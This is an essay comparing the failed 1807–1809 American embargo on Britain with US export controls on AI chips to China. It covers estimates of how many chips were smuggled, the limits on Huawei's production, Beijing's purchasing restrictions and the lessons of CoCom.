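Opponents of the embargo argued in Congress that smuggling was continual and the law was unenforceable. Historians have generally taken a similar view. Frankel (1982), in *The 1807–1809 Embargo Against Great Britain*, lists weak enforcement as the first of two usual explanations for the embargo's failure, but disputes it with price data from the United States and Britain.

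The embargo failed to make Britain lift its restrictions on neutral trade, and Congress then abandoned the policy. Smuggling could have contributed to one of these failures without contributing much to the other.

### Official exports before and during the embargo

Accounts of the embargo often cite a fall in American exports from $108 million in 1807 to $22 million in 1808. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) gives the components that add up to these totals.

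| Millions of dollars | 1807 | 1808 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of American products | 48.7 | 9.4 | 81% |
| Re-exports of foreign products | 59.6 | 13.0 | 78% |
| All exports | 108.3 | 22.4 | 79% |
| Imports for use in the United States | 85.1 | 45.1 | 47% |

The Treasury's year ran from October to September, so its figures for 1808 include the last twelve weeks before the embargo. At the average rate for 1807, merchants would have exported about $25 million in those weeks, more than the $22 million recorded for the whole year. Exports varied with the season, and Frankel thinks customs officers knowingly let some ships go in the first weeks of the embargo, so legal exports under it were probably not zero. But most of the $22 million must have left before the ban.

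The official figures also leave out smuggling, since a captain who sailed without papers did not report his cargo. British records are more useful, because an American who had broken the embargo had no reason to conceal that in Liverpool. According to Irwin, the tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80 per cent between 1807 and 1808. That figure excludes American goods carried in British ships, as much of the flour from Eastport was.

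### Prices in Charleston and Liverpool

Smuggled goods affect prices even if nobody records them. If American cotton had kept reaching Liverpool in the usual quantities, planters could have sold it for about the usual price, and British spinners would not have paid much more than before.

*War and Welfare* (O'Rourke, 2006) reports Frankel's cotton price figures, which show a very different pattern. Cotton cost 27.5 per cent more in Liverpool than in Charleston in 1807, and 293 per cent more in the last two months of the embargo. Cotton worth $10 in Charleston would then have sold for about $39 in Liverpool. Frankel concluded that the embargo had almost ended trade between the United States and Britain.

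Irwin reached a similar conclusion from monthly prices within the United States. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice made up about two-thirds of American-produced exports, and their average price fell by about 27 per cent between December 1807 and June 1808. It began to recover towards the end of 1808, which Irwin thinks is consistent with merchants' growing willingness to break the law. By March 1809, the price of imported goods had risen by about a third. A farmer could therefore buy about 45 per cent less in imported goods with the same crop than before the embargo.

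A price gap measures how hard it is to move goods, and it can stay wide even when there is a lot of smuggling. In 1808 smugglers were taking large amounts of flour across Passamaquoddy Bay, yet flour cost 285 per cent more in Jamaica than at Eastport, almost the same gap as for cotton. But smuggling on the scale of normal trade would have brought the prices much closer together.

### How much the smugglers carried

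The stories of crowded beaches and armed rafts are compatible with the economists' figures, because normal American trade was so large. If 150,000 barrels of flour passed through Eastport in 1808, as local accounts claim, they were worth slightly less than $1 million at the Eastport price of $6.50 a barrel, or 2 per cent of the value of American products exported in 1807. At the Indian Island price of $12.50, they were worth nearly 4 per cent. Replacing the lost exports would have taken dozens of harbours as busy as Eastport.

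The traffic into Canada also looks smaller when measured in dollars. Jennings quotes a January 1809 report that a traveller counted 700 sleighs between Montreal and Middlebury, Vermont. If half were going north with ten barrels of flour each, the flour was worth about $23,000 at Eastport prices. Irwin writes that historians do not believe the volume of trade across Lake Champlain was very large.

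The flour trade with the West Indies was different. Americans shipped 251,706 barrels to the British islands in 1807, so the flour reported at Eastport equalled about 60 per cent of a normal year's supply, though some of that flour went elsewhere. Irwin quotes the historian Herbert Heaton, who thought that nobody could have prevented embargo-breaking in the western hemisphere but that "against Europe the Embargo was largely effective".

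Relief varied even within the West Indies. Flour reached $55 a barrel at Havana in October 1808, while Barbados had 7,000 barrels, more than it could sell. In June, a letter writer in Barbados told Americans that they had "calculated erroneously" if they expected to starve the island, and mentioned flour brought by a fleet, salted provisions from Ireland, and fish from Halifax and Newfoundland. Smugglers were therefore only one of several sources of food, and cutting them off would have hurt some islands much more than others.

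### What the trade war cost each country

Frankel identified a second usual explanation for the embargo's failure, that it hurt the United States more than Britain, and disputed it too. The relative price of imported farm products rose more in Britain than the relative price of manufactured goods did in the United States, so by that measure Britain suffered the greater shock.

Some of the price increase in Britain had other causes. Frankel notes that the British harvest of 1808 was poor and that Napoleon's blockade had almost cut off grain from the Baltic. Grain would have been expensive in London that year even if American ships had kept coming.

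Irwin estimated the cost to the United States as the extra money Americans would have needed to be as well off as before the embargo. At embargo prices, the imports they had used in 1807 would have cost $113 million. The exports and shipping services that had paid for those imports would have earned only $66 million, leaving a shortfall of about $47 million.

Irwin then subtracted $7.7 million for duties on the imports that still arrived, $1.5 million for net transfers from abroad and $4.6 million for the benefit of switching to American goods. The remaining $33 million was about 5 per cent of the country's output in 1807. The allowance for switching is partly a guess, but other guesses keep the result between 4.2 and 5.5 per cent. The choice of method affects the result more, as an earlier version of *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* used a different one and put the cost at 8 per cent.

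O'Rourke measured how far the price of imports, relative to exports, rose above its long-run trend in Britain, France and the United States from 1807 to 1814. He then used a simple model of the economy to estimate how much welfare each country lost as a result. The table gives the results for his middle assumption about how easily people could replace imports.

| | Increase in relative import prices | Trade as a share of the economy | Average yearly loss |
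|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% |
| France | 61.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| United States | 49.4% | 13% | 5.4% |

A country's loss is roughly its price increase multiplied by trade's share of its economy, minus what people save by switching to domestic goods. France had the largest price increase but traded little, so it lost less than the United States.

These losses include the effects of Napoleon's blockade, the embargo and the War of 1812. American losses peaked in 1814, when the Royal Navy blockaded the coast, so the 5.4 per cent is not an estimate of the loss from the embargo alone.

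O'Rourke's figures can be reconciled with Frankel's. Frankel looked at goods traded between Britain and the United States, and Britain did run short of those in 1808. O'Rourke looked at everything Britain imported over eight years, and the Royal Navy kept most of that trade moving. The embargo could therefore badly hurt British buyers of American cotton and still leave the British economy as a whole in fairly good condition.

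### Why Britain held out

British exporters needed to replace their American customers, who had bought £11.1 million worth of British goods in 1807. Opponents of the embargo told Congress that Britain had already found new markets. The new markets in 1808 came from Brazil, which began admitting British goods in January, and from Britain's new alliance with Spain. The study guide SparkNotes instead attributes them to the revolt against Spanish rule in South America, but most of the fighting there began in 1810, after the embargo had ended.

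O'Rourke's trade figures support this explanation, since the volume of British trade stayed close to its trend between 1807 and 1814. But new customers helped cotton workers less. Jennings writes that some mills closed for lack of raw cotton and that more people depended on charity.

The embargo also had little time to work. American ships that were abroad in December 1807 could still bring goods home, and they kept arriving through the spring and summer. Import prices in Boston and Philadelphia did not rise sharply until the autumn, so British manufacturers seem to have lost the American market gradually. By the time they had lost most of it, the embargo had only a few months left.

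The embargo's timing was also unlucky. The historian François Crouzet, whose work O'Rourke summarises, found that Napoleon's blockade hurt British manufacturing from mid-1807 to mid-1808, and again from the spring of 1810. The embargo was therefore tightest between those periods, when Napoleon's pressure on Britain was weakest.

Later events give this explanation some support. In 1811, during an economic downturn in Britain, the United States stopped importing British goods. According to Irwin, this apparently contributed to Britain's decision to lift some of its restrictions. Britain revoked the Orders in Council in June 1812, within days of the American declaration of war. But the 1811 measure cut British sales to the United States and did not restrict American exports, so its effect does not prove that a longer embargo would have worked.

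British politics was probably the main reason the embargo failed. Irwin argues that it failed because it did not weaken Britain's resolve to suppress neutral shipping, which ministers saw as a way to strangle the French economy. Most of the unemployed cotton workers could not vote, and Jennings adds that European governments cared little about hardship in distant colonies during a war for survival.

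Some people in Britain and its colonies also gained. In November 1808 Josiah Quincy, a Federalist congressman from Massachusetts, argued that Britain had issued the Orders in Council to hurt the Continent and to take trade from neutrals. He said the embargo served both aims by keeping American ships at home. Quincy fiercely opposed Jefferson, but part of his argument was right, since shipowners in Halifax and Saint John had taken over much of the Americans' trade with the West Indies.

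### Why Congress gave up

The embargo's cost at home explains its repeal better than evasion does. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, had predicted in 1794 that an embargo would disturb prices and revenue so badly that it might drive the government "to a disgraceful retreat".

The loss of revenue was especially serious. Customs duties supplied about 96 per cent of the federal government's income in 1807, according to Callaway. Tax revenue fell by more than half between fiscal years 1808 and 1809, and a surplus of $7 million became a deficit of $2.5 million. To continue the embargo for long, Jefferson's party would have had to borrow heavily or bring back the internal taxes it had campaigned against.

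The House of Representatives approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45 in December 1807. On 24 February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against an attempt to keep it. Irwin's breakdown of the votes within Jefferson's Republican Party shows where support had collapsed.

| Republican votes for and against the embargo | December 1807 | February 1809 |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 19–0 | 1–13 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 27–7 | 10–27 |
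| South | 28–10 | 18–16 |
| West | 8–2 | 4–3 |

Southern members of Congress were not the first to turn against the embargo, even though the South grew most of the main export crops. Irwin takes several explanations from Jennings, including the suspension of bankruptcy laws, hatred of Britain and how well southern crops kept. A planter could store his cotton and hope for a better price, while a Boston shipowner could not recover the income from a missed voyage.

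Smuggling contributed to the repeal mainly by provoking harsher enforcement, which turned law-abiding people against the embargo. Smuggling also made obedience look foolish. John Randolph, a Virginia congressman, complained in April 1808 that the embargo let rogues get rich at the expense of honest men.

We cannot use the votes to separate this resentment from ordinary economic hardship, because New England had many idle ships and unemployed sailors as well as many smugglers. Callaway writes that the government's enforcement efforts failed. That is a fair description of the disorder at Newburyport or on Lake Champlain, but the price data don't support it for American trade as a whole.

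### Whether a watertight embargo would have worked

A complete embargo would have hurt Britain more than the actual one did. If Gallatin had stopped every boat and sleigh, the British West Indies would have lost much of their remaining American flour. The planters there had influential friends in London, and after a poor harvest at home, the British government would have found it hard to send enough food.

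Stricter enforcement probably would not have changed British policy by March 1809. The embargo blocked trade with Europe most completely, but a severe shortage of American cotton did not persuade the British government to give way. Stopping the last cargoes to Europe would have raised prices there only a little further.

A complete embargo that lasted several years might have succeeded, especially if it had still been in force during the British downturn of 1811. But the actual embargo cost the United States about 5 per cent of its output and much of its revenue in little more than a year. A tighter one would have cost more and needed even harsher enforcement. Evasion weakened the embargo and helped to discredit it, but the embargo failed mainly because Britain could hold out longer than Congress.

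### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Frankel's price comparison can also be applied to chips. Restricted servers have resold in China for 50 to 100 per cent more than the server builder charged, a far smaller gap than the one for cotton in 1809. This may be because chips are easier to smuggle, but Chinese companies also have alternatives that British spinners lacked, including renting chips abroad, which limit what they will pay. The price gap alone doesn't show which explanation matters more.

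In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate the quantity of smuggled chips directly. It built one model of their diversion and another of their resale within China. Since nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, the two models should give similar totals.

The diversion model starts with a list of cases from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power, but no court has established the quantity in either case.

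Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also increases the total because investigators and journalists miss many shipments. A simplified version of the calculation follows.

1. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others. This gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents.
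2. Multiply by 0.8, Epoch AI's middle estimate of how accurate the reports are. This leaves about 153,000.
3. Divide by 0.25, its middle estimate of the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that becomes publicly known. This gives about 612,000.

Epoch AI simulated many combinations of the uncertain inputs and estimated about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

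Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the same study gives 10 to 60. In the simplified calculation, the total is about 191,000 at a rate of 80 per cent and about 1.5 million at 10 per cent, so varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly the whole interval.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects investigators to find a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a smuggler who uses a new front company for each order would leave much less evidence linking the shipments.

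Cases can also take years to become public. Prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade in October 2026 over servers bought in 2023 and 2024, and the case was not on Epoch AI's list in April. At the price per server in that indictment, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,500 chips each would make a total of about 113,000. Epoch AI thinks only about 82 per cent of the chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, so it then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

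The resale model allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million worth. The model's total for 2024 and 2025 is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

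Epoch AI averaged the two models, giving more weight to diversion, and got 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either model's own. Some of that precision may be false, because both models use several of the same news reports, and a mistake in one would affect both results.

### How the estimates compare

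The table gives two earlier estimates, from CNAS in June 2025 and from ChinaTalk, in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure from the original estimate of about 140,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
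| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS extrapolated from known cases, assuming smugglers use either small shell companies or real cloud providers that pass on some of their chips. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this information patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

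The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer were Blackwells. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as roughly one H100, although CNAS's model included many older and weaker A100s.

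The similar results are only modest confirmation, because the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work. All three also depend heavily on a few news investigations and criminal cases. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

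Smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. None of these estimates covers 2026, when the United States began licensing H200s and prosecutors broke up several large operations.

### A third of China's computing power, or 3 per cent of the world's

Whether the 660,000 H100-equivalents look large or small depends on the comparison. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for the other chips available to Chinese companies: about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports, 904,000 of Chinese chips and 1,026,000 of chips rented abroad.

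| Comparison | Total, including smuggled chips | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | about 20 million | 3% |
| Chips in China | about 2.0 million | 33% |
| Chips in China and rented chips abroad | about 3.1 million | 22% |

The share of the world's chips roughly measures how much of the supply escapes the control. A 3 per cent share means that nearly all advanced chips stay with permitted buyers and that American companies keep a very large lead in total computing power. But a small share of a huge market can still be dangerous. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents was comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI laboratory, had at the time.

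The smuggled share of China's chips is more useful for judging a policy of denial, because it indicates how much the policy would gain from better enforcement. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at home instead of 2 million. The smuggled share would be about 18 per cent at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and more than half at the top. Better enforcement would achieve less, however, if the companies that lost their smuggled chips rented others abroad.

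The smuggled chips may also matter more for training than their share of arithmetic performance suggests. By that measure, nearly half of China's legal imports were H20s, which are much better at running models than at training them. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6 per cent of the capacity it acquired for running models. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 40 per cent for training and 1 to 30 per cent for running models.

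Neither ratio measures leakage the way the export figures for 1808 do. Historians can compare trade under the embargo with trade in 1807, but nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the export controls. If they would have bought a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million, the controls were meant to block about 3.5 million after legal imports, and smugglers got 19 per cent of those through. If they would have bought only a tenth, smugglers got 43 per cent through.

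Under either assumption, the control kept out more than half of what it was meant to block. That is a partial success for a policy of denial, even if smugglers supply a third of the country's computing power.

How much the control delays the most capable developers depends on who has the smuggled chips. The 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill more than 300 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips spread among hundreds of such buyers would be of little use for training a frontier model. ChinaTalk also doubts that smuggled chips work well in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. But if a few laboratories have most of the chips, those laboratories may have lost much less computing power than the national total suggests.

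## Where the comparison breaks down

The embargo and the chip controls leaked in similar ways, but flour and AI chips are very different goods. The people who sell them and the people who are hurt by a ban also differ. Some of these differences help BIS, and others help smugglers.

### A few sellers instead of thousands

After March 1808, any farmer with a surplus could break the embargo, as could anyone with a boat or a sleigh. Nobody controlled the supply of flour, so Gallatin could not enforce the embargo by writing to a supplier.

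BIS can write directly to Nvidia because only a handful of companies design the restricted chips. TSMC makes most of them, and Nvidia buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its chips from just three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A dominant seller can also set its own terms, which no miller in Baltimore could have done with buyers in Jamaica. In early November 2026, before the remote-access rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider that refuses will struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere.

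This helps BIS a great deal at the top of the supply chain, but much less among the resellers further down.

The embargo's breadth also made violations easier to spot. Once Congress had banned all exports by land, an officer who saw a loaded sleigh heading for Canada did not need to know what was in it. Chip controls are narrower, which spares honest traders but lets smugglers hide their shipments among the many legal ones. Most servers that leave Malaysia are lawful cargo, so a customs officer who opens a crate has to work out which chips are inside and who will use them.

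### What happens after the goods arrive

Millers often branded their barrels, but a smuggler could repack the flour, and once a baker had used it there was nothing left to trace. A chip has a serial number and keeps running for years, during which it needs electricity, cooling, maintenance and up-to-date software.

AI chips are useful only where there is enough electricity to run them, whereas a merchant's flour needed only a dry warehouse. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can need 7 megawatts before cooling. China has required companies to keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong, which cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The H200 draws as much power as the H100, so the 600,000 chips reportedly stored there would need about 420 megawatts.

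A smuggled cluster leaves evidence that smuggled flour did not, such as a large electricity bill or a request for spare parts. Nvidia can also refuse to repair the machines. These differences help BIS mainly while the chips are still in a country whose government will help the agency. American investigators cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and its owner can hire a local technician for repairs.

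### Small, valuable and soon outclassed

Chips are far easier to carry than flour. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025. If these had all been H100s in eight-chip servers weighing 290 pounds each, the servers would have weighed about 24 million pounds in total. The flour that reportedly passed through Eastport, a single harbour in Maine, in 1808 weighed more than 29 million pounds. BIS therefore has little hope of stopping chips by watching borders.

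However, chips become outdated quickly, which helps BIS if its aim is to preserve a lead. Flour from one harvest is about as good as flour from the next, but each generation of chips outperforms the last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the major American designers sold from 2022 to 2025. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. On that forecast, their share would fall to about 1.5 per cent a year later, even if every chip still worked. Smugglers therefore have to bring in more each year to keep China's position from slipping.

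But an outclassed chip can still be valuable. By the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Scarcity had raised the price much faster than age had lowered it. An old chip also does as many calculations as it did when it was new, so if BIS is worried about a dangerous use that needs a fixed amount of computation, better chips elsewhere do not make the old ones safer.

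### Who pays at home

The embargo cost the United States about 5 per cent of its output. When the government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned President Trump that the company would lose $5.5 billion (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). That was about 0.02 per cent of American output. Few voters noticed, and the chip controls have already lasted more than three times as long as the embargo.

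However, a loss that falls on one company gives it a strong reason to lobby. Huang lobbied Trump in person before the administration agreed in July 2025 to license the H20. Lobbying may not have been decisive, since the administration reportedly also wanted China to relax its own controls on critical minerals. Still, Nvidia needed only a new licensing decision, whereas a shipowner in Salem needed Congress to repeal a law. Public anger is unlikely to end the chip controls as it ended the embargo. Officials are more likely to relax them one product at a time.

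### What China makes for itself

Britain made up for lost American trade partly with new markets in Brazil and Spain, whereas China is trying to make the missing goods itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for everything smuggled through 2025 but less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

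The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips and is hard to make. Epoch AI estimated how many of each Huawei chip the available HBM would support.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
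| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. The estimate for smuggled memory is speculative because it rests on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

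The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. If Huawei could not build the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM, its output would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or a seventh.

Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Blablová and Rahman estimated in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, against 90 per cent at TSMC for a similar process. At that rate, SMIC would need at least 1.8 times as much silicon to make the same number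 of working chips. JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware also suggest that a finished Huawei processor takes about eight months to make, while TSMC takes about three for similar technology.

For now, though, SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can supply with memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC also makes phone chips and serves Huawei's rivals. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware says depends on SMIC and on scarce memory.

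China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Forecasts that far ahead could be badly wrong, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not close it.

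### Beijing's limits on American chips

British officials in 1808 welcomed every barrel of American flour, but the Chinese government turns away many of the chips the United States has agreed to sell. In July 2026 China told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Total purchases might be below 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May.

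*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials asked companies to use Chinese processors for running models, since weaker chips are more adequate for that than for training. James reports that each company could keep only a small part of its American allowance on the mainland.

The companies want far more. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules.

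Beijing is thus doing some of BIS's work. Its rationing also weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent on them.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese industry

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno argue that the controls may be accelerating Chinese innovation. They cite the advanced phone Huawei released in 2023 and DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on comparatively few chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the chip shortage with more efficient methods.

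Prices show how the controls could help Huawei. Its Ascend 950DT costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 outside China and has nearly seven times the arithmetic performance, so a buyer free to choose at those prices would readily take the B300. But sellers in China ask more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the server holds eight chips, each costs about ten times as much as Huawei's, and Huawei's chip provides more arithmetic per yuan.

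More customers can also improve Huawei's software. Many developers find it harder to use than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek gave up an attempt to train a model on Huawei chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, this could change as Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips run more work on Huawei's and report the faults. Huawei would fix them, and the improved software would attract more work.

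The best reply is that a shortage of memory, rather than a lack of demand, limits Huawei's output. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months because HBM was scarce. When a company already sells everything it can make, extra demand raises its prices before it raises its output. The United States also restricts the machines and memory that Huawei and its suppliers need to expand. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made competing with Nvidia slower and more expensive.

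China's push for its own chips also began before 2022. A 2017 government plan named AI hardware as a weakness, and large subsidies followed. Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it would protect Huawei's market even if BIS licensed every sale. American laboratories can copy China's efficient training methods and apply them to many more chips.

The reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the 2030s. High prices give Huawei and its memory suppliers money to build factories, and nobody can know how fast they would have grown without the controls. The evidence so far is consistent with the controls having reduced China's computing power while improving its chipmakers' long-term prospects.

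### CoCom

The United States acted alone in 1807, but it had partners when it later tried to deny technology to a rival. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, such as computers and machine tools, and each government enforced them at home. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. It lasted until 1994.

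CoCom was closer in purpose to the AI chip controls than the embargo was, since it was also a policy of denial. Lind and Mastanduno draw three unfavourable lessons from CoCom.

First, the list of restricted goods kept growing because civilian technology also helped the Soviet military, American presidents used the controls to punish Soviet conduct, and politicians feared looking weak. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 using trucks built in a factory with Western equipment, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers.

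The Soviet Union also got around CoCom's export controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology. Companies also sold it to the Soviets, including Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which supplied computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

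Finally, the controls strained alliances. After the Polish government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Others judge CoCom more favorably. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they offer no measurement and describe its enforcement as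 poor.

The figures for the American lead are shaky. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Its mid-1970s figure is at least twice Mountain's estimate for about the same time. Both estimates came from people with a stake in the controls, and neither separates the effect of the controls from that of the Soviet economy's failings.

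Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno think such problems held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. But if the Pentagon was even roughly right that stolen equipment shortened the West's lead by several years, then the Soviets could use much of what they obtained, and keeping it from them was worthwhile.

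Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet ones were, as their success with solar panels and batteries shows. A smuggled chip or machine is therefore probably worth more to China than its equivalent was to the Soviet Union. That makes leaks more damaging, but it also makes it more valuable for BIS to block each chip.

### What allies add

Jefferson acted alone. When American provisions stopped, the West Indies could still get some from Ireland and Nova Scotia, and no foreign government had agreed to stop those shipments. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, has compared controls by one country to "damming half the river".

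Agreement with allies extends the controls to suppliers outside the United States. China's factories need lithography machines from the Netherlands and other tools from Japan, and its chip designers want memory from South Korea. Agreement also adds the help of foreign customs officers and courts, which can act where American officials have no authority.

Agreement among countries can also set a common starting date for export controls. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. More recently, the United States announced controls before its partners adopted theirs, and Chinese companies stockpiled lithography machines in the meantime.

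BIS can use its foreign direct product rule to control many foreign products without foreign governments' agreement, but foreign companies may respond by removing American parts from their designs. According to Lind and Mastanduno, such restrictions helped reduce American companies' share of the world satellite market from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

Allies are also harder to persuade now. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against a formal successor to CoCom, because it would force these countries to choose sides publicly. Galeev and Sastry attribute what success CoCom had to cooperation, so they want stronger joint institutions. A short list of controlled machines and memory, agreed among the few countries that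 make them and taking effect on the same day, would meet much of both concerns.

Even a short list depends on a steady American position. Chatham House describes recent policy as inconsistent, with the administration relaxing chip controls while Congress tries to tighten them. A Dutch minister who has asked ASML to give up sales in China can reasonably ask why Nvidia was allowed to sell $2.4 billion of chips there in one quarter.

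## Ways to verify where chips are and who uses them

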